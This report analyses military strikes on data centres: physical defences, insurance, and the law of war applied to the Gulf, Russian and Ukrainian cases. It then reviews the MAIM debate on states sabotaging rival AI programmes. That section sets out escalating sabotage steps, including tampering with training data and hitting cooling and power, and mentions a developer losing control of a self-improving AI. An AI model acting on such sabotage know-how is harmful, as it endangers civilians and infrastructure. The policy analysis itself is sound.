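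A net can stop a small drone or make it explode early. It does little against a large drone with a heavy warhead and nothing against a cruise missile like those that hit Bahrain in July. The Russian oil company Rosneft warned in a leaked document that many of these barriers could not guarantee safety from explosions or debris. Operators also cannot seal a data centre completely, because its heat has to escape.

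The same heat makes data centres harder to camouflage. *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* (Cawley, 2026) reports that Russia may hide its sites or even put them underground. Paint and netting might confuse a drone that navigates by camera, but they are unlikely to hide a 63-megawatt site like Kaluga, whose position is public and whose cooling plant gives off heat day and night.

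### Air defence

Active defence begins with radar, cameras and radio sensors that detect approaching drones. Makers of counter-drone systems quote prices from a couple of hundred thousand dollars to a few million, depending on the size of the site. That is very little for an operator spending billions on chips.

Responding to an incoming drone or missile is difficult. Stokel-Walker explains that aviation law usually forbids companies from jamming a drone's signal or shooting it down without official permission. Some newer drones do not transmit a control signal, so a jammer has nothing to block. Defending against missiles falls to the armed forces and requires far more expensive weapons. The Pentagon's request for 373 THAAD interceptors averages nearly $13 million each.

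Those interceptors are scarce, and data centres compete for them with airports, cities and military bases. The Gulf states found that air defence reduces hits but does not prevent them all, so a site also needs a plan for the drones and missiles that get through. RUSI asks who should provide physical protection, and whether governments should require it for foreign-owned sites on their soil. Many governments would struggle to decide which sites to defend first, because they do not know which essential services run in which buildings.

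### Going underground

Enough rock or concrete can protect servers from almost anything that hits an ordinary data centre. The Free Press Journal reports that Ukraine's digital minister told Reuters the country is moving digital infrastructure underground. It also reports that one Russian attack briefly left 100,000 households without internet. Olshansky thinks burying a data centre deep enough for real protection is hardly realistic.

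They may both be right, since the minister did not say how much Ukraine would move. A government can put its most important registers and network equipment in a bunker, where they need little space and power, but a commercial hosting company would have to bury everything it rents out. A large AI site is even harder to protect this way, because a gigawatt of computers underground has to send about a gigawatt of heat to the surface through equipment that remains exposed, and its power lines also come in from outside. Burial would protect the chips, which are the hardest part to replace, but damage to the cooling equipment or power lines could still interrupt the service.

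### State control

In late August 2026 Russian President Vladimir Putin signed an order that lets the government temporarily take control of critical infrastructure if the operator does not protect it adequately, including from drones. The Record, citing the newspaper Kommersant, reports that the order covers energy, transport, telecoms and utilities, and that it also affects data centres, particularly those that serve government agencies, banks and large service providers.

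Such a threat can make a careless operator spend money, but it cannot provide the air defence and replacement chips that operators mainly lack. The state already controlled the air defence, and no one could get the chips. Yandex, the country's largest technology company, lost three sites within seven weeks of the decree. Seven weeks is too short to judge new building rules, but the state could have deployed air defences in that time if it had any to spare. Nikita Tsaplin, who runs the hosting provider RUVDS, expects investment costs to rise considerably and customers to eventually pay for the increase.

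Taking over a site may even increase the danger to it, since an enemy could cite state control as a sign of military use, though that would not necessarily make an attack lawful. Some Russian businesses would prefer to leave. The news outlet RBC reported that they were discussing with the government whether to build data centres in countries that Moscow considers "friendly".

### Who pays

Insurance covers less of the loss from an attack than many companies assume. According to Abuwasel, standard property and business-interruption policies often exclude acts of war. Companies can buy specialised war-risk cover, but insurers contest many claims, and the price of this cover in the Gulf has risen since the strikes.

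The attacker is unlikely to pay either. In 1898 the US Navy cut telegraph cables that a British company operated in Cuba, and in 1923 an arbitration tribunal ruled that the United States owed the company nothing, because the cutting was a legitimate act of war. Abuwasel expects claims over the Gulf strikes to fail for the same reason, though that depends on whether a court would also regard the strikes as legitimate.

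That leaves the provider and its customers. Abuwasel cites a Dubai case about a charter flight that could not take off because Saudi Arabia had closed its airspace during the war in Yemen. The courts decided in 2017 that the operator should have foreseen the disruption and had to bear the loss. He thinks they would treat a cloud provider in a conflict zone the same way, unless its contract expressly shifted the risk to the customer. Providers may still end up better off. Amazon's shares rose about 3% after the March strikes, and analysts expected customers to start paying for capacity in more than one region. In TechTarget's *Geopolitics reshapes data protection plans*, Mir Kashifuddin, a partner at the consultancy PwC, said that many organisations are already spreading their work over more providers and regions.

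### Stargate UAE and the choice of site

Reuters reported on 11 September 2026 that the UAE was revising its plan for a 5-gigawatt AI project in Abu Dhabi because of the war, citing six people familiar with the matter (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The original design was a single campus of ten square miles. Four of the six people said the UAE would probably build a network of data centres across the country instead.

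NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* gives more detail from the Reuters report. Officials are considering interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and additional power and cooling. They might put the most sensitive data, including military information, underground or inside mountains. Most of the UAE is flat, so the mountain sites would be in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. The hub's present location is a problem because it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed and which Iran has already attacked.

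So far, only unnamed people have described this plan. G42, the Emirati company in charge, told Reuters that work was progressing as planned, but that it keeps reviewing the details for security. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, one-gigawatt cluster, and its builders expected to switch on the first 200 megawatts before the end of 2026. They appear to be going ahead with the part they have already paid for and redesigning the other four gigawatts.

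OpenAI's share is less certain. It was expected to take a fifth of the full capacity, but more than a year after the announcement nobody had signed a lease, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. OpenAI says it is making progress. The war is an obvious reason to hesitate, but leases of that size can stall for many other reasons.

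Martin expects the recent attacks to influence where companies build, and thinks large countries such as the United States and China have an advantage because they can put sites far from any likely front. The Gulf still has the cheap energy and state money that attracted the industry. A company that wants both can build there and keep a copy of its data elsewhere. Olshansky recommends roughly this, because two copies are better than a single copy, however well protected.

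## When does the law of war allow an attack on a data centre?

The law of war prohibits attacks on civilian objects and allows attacks on military objectives, subject to conditions. A data centre can be either, and its status can change when a tenant arrives or leaves. An attack is unlawful unless the attacker first establishes that the site is a military objective, checks that the evidence is good enough, looks for a less harmful way to attack, and judges that the expected civilian harm is not excessive.

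The law of war, including its limits on targets, applies equally to an aggressor and a state acting in self-defence. The UN Charter separately governs whether a state may use force at all.

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine have joined it. Iran, Israel and the United States have not, but customary law binds all five states. It consists of rules that states follow because they accept them as legally binding, even without a treaty. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from March 2026, identifies the main targeting rules as customary and cites the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual for each. The Protocol and custom may differ on reprisals, which matters for data centres. Reprisals are unlawful attacks intended to make an enemy stop breaking the law. The Protocol forbids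 its parties to carry them out against civilian objects, but the United States disputes that custom does too.

### The two-part test

A hypothetical data centre on the edge of a large city has 4,000 servers in four halls. An army rents 40 of them, all in one hall, and uses them to search drone video for enemy vehicles. The other tenants include a bank, a food-delivery company and a hospital that keeps its patient records there. Twelve technicians work in the building at night. The army's enemy has a cruise missile that can reach it.

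Under Article 52(2) of the Protocol, a data centre is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must "make an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

A commercial data centre is not military by nature, and its location rarely matters unless it stands on a base. That leaves its use, meaning what the site does now, and its purpose, meaning what the enemy intends to do with it. The imagined site meets the first condition by its use, because searching drone video helps the army fight, even though the army rents only 1% of the servers. Michael Schmitt, a law professor, explains in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that a power plant supplying a command post contributes to military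 action even if nearly all its electricity goes to civilians. The site would not meet that condition if the army used its 40 servers only for the personnel files of civilian park rangers.

An army's contract with a cloud provider is not enough to make a data centre a lawful target, because the building itself has to serve the army. According to Just Security, a data centre also does not become a target just because a company once trained a model there that soldiers now use. This protects many AI campuses, since the trained model runs on other machines, but it would not protect a campus that was still updating the model for the army.

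Lawyers disagree most about purpose. Schmitt requires reliable evidence that the enemy will use the object for military ends, not just that it could be converted. For example, he considers a warehouse of ordinary electronic parts civilian if the parts could go into drones but no army has bought them. Alcala and Nasu, in their Lieber Institute article, interpret purpose more broadly. They think a contract for military use can be enough evidence of future use, and that specialised computers with exceptional processing power could qualify because they offer the enemy an alternative source of computing.

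A signed contract for the army to move into a particular hall next month would probably satisfy both sides, but they would disagree about a hall of fast GPUs that nobody had rented. Schmitt's reading looks safer for AI compute because almost any accelerator can do military work, so a test based on capacity would put most of a country's AI data centres at risk as soon as war began. Alcala and Nasu do, however, reject any presumption that such sites are targets, and they still require a definite military advantage.

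### Do copies elsewhere protect a site?

Suppose the army keeps copies of its software and video at another site and can restart there in three hours. If it normally searches 2,000 hours of drone video a day, a missile that destroys the first site delays the search of about 250 hours. Alcala and Nasu think that when the same information exists in several places, destroying one server might not bring the military advantage the law requires, even if the data are valuable. Without that advantage, the site would not be a military objective, and attacking it would be unlawful even if it harmed no one.

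Just Security argues instead that destroying one of several copies still gives a definite but limited advantage. The site remains a lawful target in principle, but the smaller advantage justifies less harm to civilians.

The two positions would often lead to the same decision, because a small advantage rarely justifies much civilian harm. They differ for a remote site with few civilian tenants. After the Gulf strikes, most AWS customers restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still reach, as Mint notes, and an army with similar needs could have done the same. But an army that lost a large cluster of chips might wait months for replacements. The case that an attack offers a definite military advantage is therefore stronger for a large AI cluster than for a few servers storing files.

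### The whole building or only some servers?

Most states and scholars treat a building as a single object, so the whole building becomes a military objective once one part of it contributes to military action. Separate buildings are assessed separately, so if the four halls were four buildings, the attacker could aim only at the one where the army rents space. Schmitt, who is in the minority, thinks that if an attacker can identify the military part of a building and strike only that part, the rest stays civilian.

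Moffet and Travers, two scholars at Queen's University Belfast, take the strictest view in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. They argue that an attack on a mixed site may be indiscriminate because a missile cannot target individual servers. They rely on the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. It treats a cyberattack on a whole data centre as indiscriminate when a more focused one could reach the military servers. That reasoning is weaker when no focused option exists, since the majority would then regard the building as one lawful objective and consider the harm the attack would cause.

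### Doubt, checking and the choice of method

An attacker must gather its evidence before the attack. Under the prevailing view, it must treat the object as civilian if doubt remains. The American manual also directs commanders to presume that an object is protected unless their information shows otherwise. The attacker does not need absolute certainty. According to Just Security, doubt is a matter of degree, and how much is tolerable depends on the value of the target, the chance of success and the harm a mistake would do.

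Suppose the attacker knows only that the army rents servers from a provider with six buildings in the region. If each building is equally likely to hold the servers, a strike on any one has a five-in-six chance of hitting a purely civilian building, a risk no reasonable commander could accept. A recent document naming the hall where the servers are would be much better evidence.

Even good evidence that an army is using a data centre can go out of date quickly, because cloud software can move work to other machines in minutes. Article 57 requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify its target, and to cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military. A similar problem can arise when an attacker fires a cruise missile at a civilian place because of an alleged temporary military presence. Truth Hounds (2026), a Ukrainian human-rights group, examined Russian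 strikes of this kind and argues that the delay between launch and impact raises serious legal concerns.

The attacker must then choose the method that spares civilians as far as is feasible. For the imagined site, it should consider a cyber operation that shuts the army out of its 40 servers, a precise strike on one hall, and a strike on the outdoor power equipment. Striking the power equipment would probably cause less fire among the racks but would still cut off the hospital. A night attack would put only 12 technicians at risk. A warning could get them out, but it would also give the army time to move its work, and the duty to warn applies only where circumstances permit. The attacker need not choose a less harmful method that would probably fail.

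### Weighing the civilian harm

The last test is proportionality. An attack on a military objective is still unlawful if the attacker should expect civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law sets no ratio, so two honest commanders can reach different answers. Both must consider all the legally relevant effects of the attack, but lawyers dispute which effects those are.

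One dispute is whether damage to civilian property inside the building counts as civilian harm. The United States and Israel do not count the civilian parts of an indivisible military objective, so under their approach the loss of the other 3,960 servers would not count. The ICRC and many others would count the servers that the attacker could identify as purely civilian. Both sides count harm to the technicians, who remain civilians even inside a lawful target, and to nearby homes and passers-by.

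Another dispute is whether civilian data, such as the bank's records and the hospital's files, counts as an "object". If it does, an attacker may not target it, and destroying it counts as damage to a civilian object. Otherwise, only harm to people and physical things matters. Those who say data is not an object traditionally argue that nobody can see or touch it, and that the drafters in 1977 had physical things in mind. Critics reply that erasing a country's medical or pension records could hurt civilians more than smashing a few machines, so excluding data would leave the greater harm uncovered.

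CCDCOE's *Scenario 12*, from a NATO-accredited cyber-defence centre in Tallinn, considers whether military data, essential civilian data and propaganda count as objects under the law of war. The question is difficult partly because, if civilian files are objects, military files can be military objectives. CCDCOE's *Military objectives* notes a further disagreement over whether an operation that only manipulates data is an "attack". A missile strike certainly is, so for physical strikes the dispute is about how much harm to count. If data is an object, an attacker that could foresee the permanent data losses in AWS's Gulf regions would have to count them alongside the burnt servers.

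Lawyers broadly agree that an attacker must count knock-on deaths, injuries and physical damage that it can reasonably foresee, even if they happen far from the blast. If the hospital's system fails and patients die, those deaths count. Inconvenience alone does not count, so people in Dubai being unable to reach their bank accounts matters only if it led to something like severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether the loss of a service can count as harm when nobody is hurt.

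This rule leaves out most of what users notice when a data centre fails. Boston 25 News' *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure*, an Associated Press report, describes people in dozens of Russian cities, and in Kazakhstan, Belarus and Armenia, who could not order taxis or use banking services after the raid on Yandex's Vladimir site. Those failures alone would probably count for little. The loss of other services could lead more directly to physical harm. Andrii Sybiha, Ukraine's foreign minister, said that strikes on Ukrainian data centres endanger the rapid delivery of missile and drone alerts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*. Someone who gets no alert may not reach a shelter. Moffet and Travers also cite software that runs water and desalination plants, and suggest that some of these systems may now deserve the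 special protection that the law gives to drinking water.

The weak point is foreseeability, because outsiders can seldom find out which services run in which building. An attacker who doesn't know may therefore have little knock-on harm to count. The duty to verify limits how far ignorance is an excuse. An attacker who knows that a large commercial cloud serves a whole city should at least expect its tenants to include hospitals and emergency services.

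A strike on the imagined site could be lawful or unlawful, depending on the facts. If an offensive was under way, the army had nowhere else to search its video, and the hospital kept copies of its data abroad, many lawyers would accept a night strike. If the army could restart in three hours and the hospital could not, the strike would be very hard to justify.

### Iran's reasons

Abuwasel reports that Iranian state media argued that the AWS sites were legitimate targets because the American armed forces use AI systems hosted on AWS, such as Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations. This is partly true, since the Pentagon has a cloud contract with Amazon and uses Claude. But the legal test applies to each building, and AWS has data centres in many countries, so the Pentagon's use of AWS does not by itself make these sites legitimate targets.

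An American rule requires contractors to keep military data in the United States or on American bases unless they have special authorisation. The AWS sites were not on American bases, which counts against Iran's claim. According to Just Security, the United States would hesitate to authorise an exception for classified data.

The rule doesn't prove that the sites had no military use. It concerns storage, and according to Just Security, any military use was more likely to involve running AI, because armies want computing close to the fighting to get quick answers. That is a weak reason to run a language model in the Gulf, because a long cable adds very little delay compared with the seconds the model takes to write its reply. It is a better reason for processing video there, since video could overload a long link. The rule also doesn't cover the armed forces of other countries, which might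 have rented servers at the sites.

Iran's explanation makes its legal position worse. According to state television, the Revolutionary Guard attacked to "identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. An attacker has to know that role before it fires. If the translation is accurate, Iran admitted to serious doubt about that role, so the sites should have been protected from attack.

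Moffet and Travers call the Iranian strikes likely war crimes, but Just Security says that nobody can judge this definitively without knowing what ran in the buildings and what Iran knew. On the public evidence, the strikes of 1 March look unlawful. Iran could change that assessment only by showing that it had specific intelligence at the time.

The cruise-missile attack on Bahrain in July is even harder to defend. Amazon had already moved its customers elsewhere, so even if its site there had once helped the American military, it probably no longer did. Iran described the attack as revenge for an American strike on a nuclear power plant. Iran has not joined the Protocol, but customary law allows reprisals, if at all, only after a demand and a warning, and only against the state responsible for the original violation. Schmitt points out that Iran could not answer American violations by bombing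 Kuwait, and the same reasoning applies to Bahrain.

### American and Israeli strikes in Tehran

Far less is known about the Tehran strikes. Moffet and Travers report that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres there on 5 March. They do not think there is enough information to judge whether the attacks were lawful. SMEX cites reports that one of the data centres had links to the Revolutionary Guard. A site that processed the Guard's intelligence would clearly be a military objective, but ownership by the Guard or an association with it would not be enough to make a site one.

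The missile that hit Bank Sepah's data centre on 11 March, apparently American or Israeli according to Georgia Tech, raises the same problem. A bank's computers are not a military objective just because the state runs the bank. The attacker would need evidence that this data centre supported the fighting, and has given none in public.

### Russia's reasons

Russia's defence ministry has named a military use for most of the Ukrainian sites it says it hit. Sputnik's *Russia Strikes Data Centers to Cripple Digital Backbone of Ukraine’s Military Command* (2026), from Russian state media, reports that the ministry justified its September strike on the Parkovy centre in Kyiv by saying the site processed and transmitted data for the Ukrainian army. If these claims are true, most of the sites would meet the first condition. A telecoms centre that carries the army's traffic contributes to military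 action even if most of its users are civilians.

However, only the ministry's claims support them. Russia would also have to show a definite advantage from each strike, which is difficult because Ukraine's internet is so decentralised. A Ukrainian official told reporters to expect only local disruption. If the army's traffic switches to another route within minutes, the strike gains Russia less.

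Other Russian explanations don't fit the legal test. A retired colonel told Sputnik that the strikes also aimed to disrupt the state and the economy, and that their effects would show in Ukraine's approach to negotiations. Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026) quotes another Russian description of the strikes in its headline. Political pressure and lost entertainment are not military advantages. These remarks don't prove that a particular strike was unlawful, since an attacker may have several motives, but they suggest that Russia was targeting an industry, while the law requires a separate decision about each building.

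The attack on Datagroup also raises the question of proportionality. The site stood in a central business district of Kyiv, and the drone killed four people in the area. Whether that harm was excessive depends on what the site did for Ukrainian intelligence. Russia said that Ukrainian military intelligence used the site, but Sybiha denied that it was a military target.

### Ukraine's reasons

Ukraine struck Yandex data centres to disrupt Russian military planning and communications, according to a Politico article reproduced in Fakti.bg's *Data Center Strikes*. That aim is valid if Russia's armed forces used those sites. Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of war, told Politico that a data centre could be a lawful target if it holds military intelligence or AI tools for military purposes. But UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia* reports that he does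 not think bot networks or propaganda accounts alone would be enough. Zelenskyy's suggestion that the strikes quietened Russian bots therefore does not help Ukraine's case.

Yandex's supercomputers illustrate the dispute over purpose. On Alcala and Nasu's broad reading, Ukraine could argue that Russia has few machines of this kind and would turn to them for military work. On Schmitt's reading, Ukraine would need reliable evidence that Russia planned to do so. Ukraine would need the same kind of evidence for the unfinished Sberbank site in Balakovo, because it was not yet running anything. President Putin's order that private operators reserve 10% of their capacity for the state would help Ukraine's argument only if that capacity was meant for the armed forces.

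Zelenskyy also justified the campaign as an answer to Russia, saying "We always respond in kind" (Hyatt, 2026). An unnamed official told Politico that Ukraine wanted to show that both sides could play this game. This justification has no legal force. Ukraine did not need a reprisal to justify hitting a Yandex site that was a military objective, and the Protocol forbade reprisals against a civilian one, whatever Russia had done.

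A campaign that weakens the Russian economy raises the question of whether an object can be attacked because of the revenue it earns. The United States thinks it can. Its manual includes objects that support the enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, such as oil exports that pay for the fighting. Schmitt and most states reject this, because almost any productive business supports a war through taxes, and the link between a lost sale and a missing tank is indirect and uncertain. A tribunal that settled claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia weakened the distinction between economic and military advantage when it treated pressure to end a war as a clear military advantage. Schmitt thinks this makes the word "military" meaningless.

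The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the "War-Sustaining" Debate* takes up the same question for refineries, where the argument for allowing attacks is stronger because the army also burns the fuel. A rule broad enough to cover Yandex, which sells taxi rides and advertising, would also cover Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which pay taxes in the United States. Because the United States was at war with Iran, it has more to lose from its own reading of the law than most countries.

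Zelenskyy said that the Wildberries warehouses Ukraine attacked in the summer supplied parts for drones. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* counts 21 strikes in that campaign and warns that Ukraine, in justifying them, came to treat the whole company as the target. Three raids on Yandex in four days raise the same concern. Joseph Jarnacki of RUSI thinks that attacks on data centres like these probably violate the law of war. That is a reasonable presumption for the Yandex raids unless Ukraine gives evidence of military work at each site. With that evidence, Ukraine's legal case would be as strong as Russia's best one.

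### Host countries and company staff

An army can rent servers in a country that is not at war. Israel's Unit 8200, for example, kept data on Azure servers in the Netherlands. If one of Israel's enemies had known this, the building might have met the two-part test because of how it was used. But even if a missile strike on it had complied with the targeting rules, it would also have been an attack on the Netherlands, which the UN Charter prohibits unless the attacker can claim self-defence against that country or has the Security Council's authority.

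The UAE and Bahrain were in a similar position before Iran attacked them. The American bases there might have raised the question of what Iran could lawfully do against American forces in those countries. According to Just Security, Iran started an armed conflict with the host countries themselves when it also bombed targets other than these bases. From then on, the law of war protected their civilian buildings as it would in any other country at war.

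The law is less clear on what a neutral state must do about such tenants. A 1907 convention lets neutral states leave telegraph and telephone cables open to warring parties, as long as they treat both sides alike. Storing intelligence or running targeting software goes well beyond carrying messages, and it is unsettled whether this permission covers such uses.

Staff of technology companies are civilians, and an enemy may not attack them. Just Security's *Digital Tech Companies in War* describes an exception for employees who directly participate in hostilities. A technician who repairs a cooling pump does not directly participate, and neither do most people who work in a data centre. An engineer who operates targeting software for the army during an attack might, and would lose protection while doing so.

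The law of war can permit an attack that is expected to kill civilians, as long as the deaths would not be excessive. Modern data centres employ few people, so a strike on one would usually be expected to kill few inside. This can make it easier to justify than a strike on a busy factory, even if it disrupts far more lives.

### The defender's duty

The army that rents the 40 servers, like every side in a war, must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks. If an army ignores this duty, its enemy must still follow all the other rules.

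Just Security proposes several ways for armies to comply with the law of war. An army can avoid data centres that serve civilians. South Korea has a separate defence data centre, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian data and services were not affected. If an army needs a commercial provider, it can keep its work in separate buildings, or in self-contained units like the portable data centres that Amazon supplies to the Pentagon. If it can't do that, it can stay out of sites that serve hospitals or banks.

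The software that cloud providers use to keep customers apart protects secrets but does nothing against a missile. Moffet and Travers therefore want civilian data centres to be physically separate from those that support military targeting. They compare mixed sites to a munitions factory in a residential area. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, stress that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risk to civilians once a war starts.

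The duty covers only what is feasible, and armies can dispute what that includes. Israel says that technology companies' clouds provide advanced chips and storage it could not get from state data centres alone. This argument is stronger for large AI models than for searching drone video or reading intelligence files, which a few dozen servers can do. Those servers would fit in a small building or a few containers, so an army that needed nothing more would struggle to justify putting them next to a hospital's records. An army that depended on thousands of scarce accelerators would have a stronger excuse, but its civilian neighbours would be in more danger because a cluster that size is worth attacking.

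## Would a state attack a rival's compute to stop its AI programme?

Every known strike on a data centre has been part of a war or its aftermath. Some strategists expect another kind of attack, in which a state at peace sabotages a rival's AI programme because it fears what the finished AI could do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), on that fear. Dan Hendrycks directs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

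The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation. A state would sabotage a rival's project as soon as it looked like a bid for dominance, and the rival, knowing this, would not make the bid.

The idea of bombing data centres to stop AI is older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called in TIME magazine for an international treaty banning the most advanced AI development, with air strikes on data centres that broke it. MAIM, at least in its simplest form, does not depend on a treaty.

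### How MAIM is supposed to work

If only one state had superintelligence, it could invent weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear arsenals. Those rivals could not trust a promise to use that power peacefully. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do all the research on the next generation. A small lead might then grow into an overwhelming one within months, or the developer might lose control of the resulting AI, which would threaten its allies as well as its enemies.

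Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage to escalate in steps:

1. Spies learn what the rival is building and where.
2. Insiders or hackers covertly damage the project, for example by tampering with its training data.
3. Open cyberattacks shut down cooling systems or power plants.
4. Missiles or drones hit the data centres.
5. The conflict widens to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They see physical attack as a last resort that should seldom be necessary. To keep the arrangement stable, they want governments to tell each other which projects would provoke sabotage and how each would escalate. They also want each side to be able to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs a chatbot, eventually through inspections. They recommend that companies build large sites far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and that governments not harden those sites heavily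 against sabotage.

*Superintelligence Strategy* does not make clear whether it is predicting that states will behave this way or arguing that they should. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that a regime of threatened sabotage could arise by default, but would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects well enough and damage them.

### When would an attack pay?

The decision comes down to a simple test. An attack pays if

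q × D > E

where q is the chance that the attack delays the rival, D is the loss that the delay avoids, and E is the expected cost of retaliation.

Suppose a government sees a 20% chance that a rival's AI project will let the rival dominate it, and rates that outcome as a loss of 1,000 points. A year's delay would halve the chance by giving the government time to catch up or negotiate, so the value of the delay, D, is 100 points. The rival trains its models on one large campus, and a missile strike has a 60% chance, q, of delaying it by a year, so q × D is 60. The government also expects a 10% chance of a limited war, which it rates as a loss of 400 points, and a certain loss of 10 points from sanctions and damaged goodwill. The expected loss from the strike, E, is therefore 50 points, slightly less than the expected benefit of 60.

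The first row of the table repeats this case, and each of the others changes one or more of the invented numbers.

| Case | q | D | q × D | E | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles, one known campus | 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 50 | Yes |
| Missiles, four known sites, of which three must fall | 0.475 | 100 | 47.5 | 50 | No |
| Missiles, one campus, 70% chance that spies have found the right place | 0.42 | 100 | 42 | 50 | No |
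| Missiles, four sites, same doubt about the locations | 0.33 | 100 | 33 | 50 | No |
| Missiles, one known campus, plus a 1% risk of a nuclear war costing 10,000 | 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 150 | No |
| Covert cyberattack, three months' delay | 0.30 | 25 | 7.5 | 3 | Yes |

Dispersing or hiding the compute lowers q enough that a missile strike is no longer worthwhile. With four sites, the attacker needs at least three of four strikes to succeed. If each has a 60% chance of success, the chance of that is 47.5%. The cyberattack gains much less than a successful missile strike, but its expected cost is low because the victim may never learn who did it. The cyberattack would still be worthwhile if that cost doubled, whereas a missile strike on the single campus is not worthwhile if E is more than a fifth higher than the government thought.

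The fifth row matters most for the United States and China. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might reasonably prefer risking American dominance to risking nuclear war.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why the nuclear comparison is so unfavourable to an attacker. The paper gives a formula for a nuclear first strike. With its symbols changed to avoid a clash with those above, the strike pays only if the prize is larger than

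(I + (1 − p) × L) ÷ p

where p is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, I is the cost of striking, and L is the loss if the enemy hits back. If I is 10 and L is 1,000, a 90% chance of disarming the enemy puts the threshold at about 122. A 10% chance puts it at 9,100, or 75 times higher.

A successful strike on a data centre, unlike a successful nuclear first strike, leaves the rival able to retaliate with its missiles, so E is the same whether or not the attack works. The paper concludes that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people at most mental work) has no credible second strike, because the winner would dominate everyone else. That might be true once somebody has won, but sabotage would have to happen earlier, while both sides still had working nuclear arsenals.

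### How much would a state expect to lose?

The case for attacking also depends on D, which depends on a forecast about superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) both argue that a decisive advantage would have to blunt a nuclear power's retaliation. *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that this would happen only if a set of demanding technical conditions all held. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any country is certain to pull far ahead. In April 2025, they put China about six months behind the United States.

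Leaders might believe the more alarming forecast, though, and act on it. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Burdette and Demelash for the American research institute RAND, sets out the variables that would push a state towards preventive war over AGI. The newsletter Import AI summarises a later version of the study as finding that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This is a problem for government advisers, because a vivid warning about what AI could do may also be an argument for bombing a rival's data centre.

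Some scholars think the discussion is inflated. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) cites MAIM as an example of the AI sector's hype about how far the technology will transform deterrence. The disagreement will probably last until someone either builds a system that transforms deterrence in this way or clearly fails to.

### Red lines and false alarms

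A threat can deter only if the other side knows what would trigger it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. Three of them concern the red line. A rival must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing it, the state making the threat must be able to monitor it, and both must understand it.

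According to MIRI, fully automated AI research is a poor red line on all three counts. It comes very late, perhaps days or weeks before a decisive advantage. Developers approach it gradually, as each new model takes over a little more of the work, so no single step would seem to justify an attack. A foreign government would also have to judge from outside how capable a model was, when even the model's developers often can't predict this.

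Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. This is a good answer to the demand for precision, but it doesn't help much with monitoring, because few outsiders could see that a laboratory had dismissed its last human researcher, whereas a power grid failure is visible to everyone.

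Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) focuses on that weakness. Satellites can count data centres, and spies can track chip purchases, but progress also comes from better algorithms, model designs and training data. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a strong model trained with much less infrastructure than its American competitors used. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

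Arnold worries that a government might miss a real breakthrough, or might mistake a national cloud-computing project for a bid for dominance and attack it. Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids were rare. If 50 of a rival's 1,000 large training runs were real bids, an intelligence service that recognised 80% of those but wrongly flagged 10% of the others would raise 135 alarms. Of these, 95, or about 70%, would be false.

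Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which would frighten governments with or without MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to push states into accepting inspections. MIRI calls this circular. A state needs to see the other side's progress before it can make a believable threat, but it would get the inspections only after the threat had worked. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to the hidden project, such as ordinary data centres or trade, but that would be a more aggressive policy than MAIM.

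### How long would sabotage delay a project?

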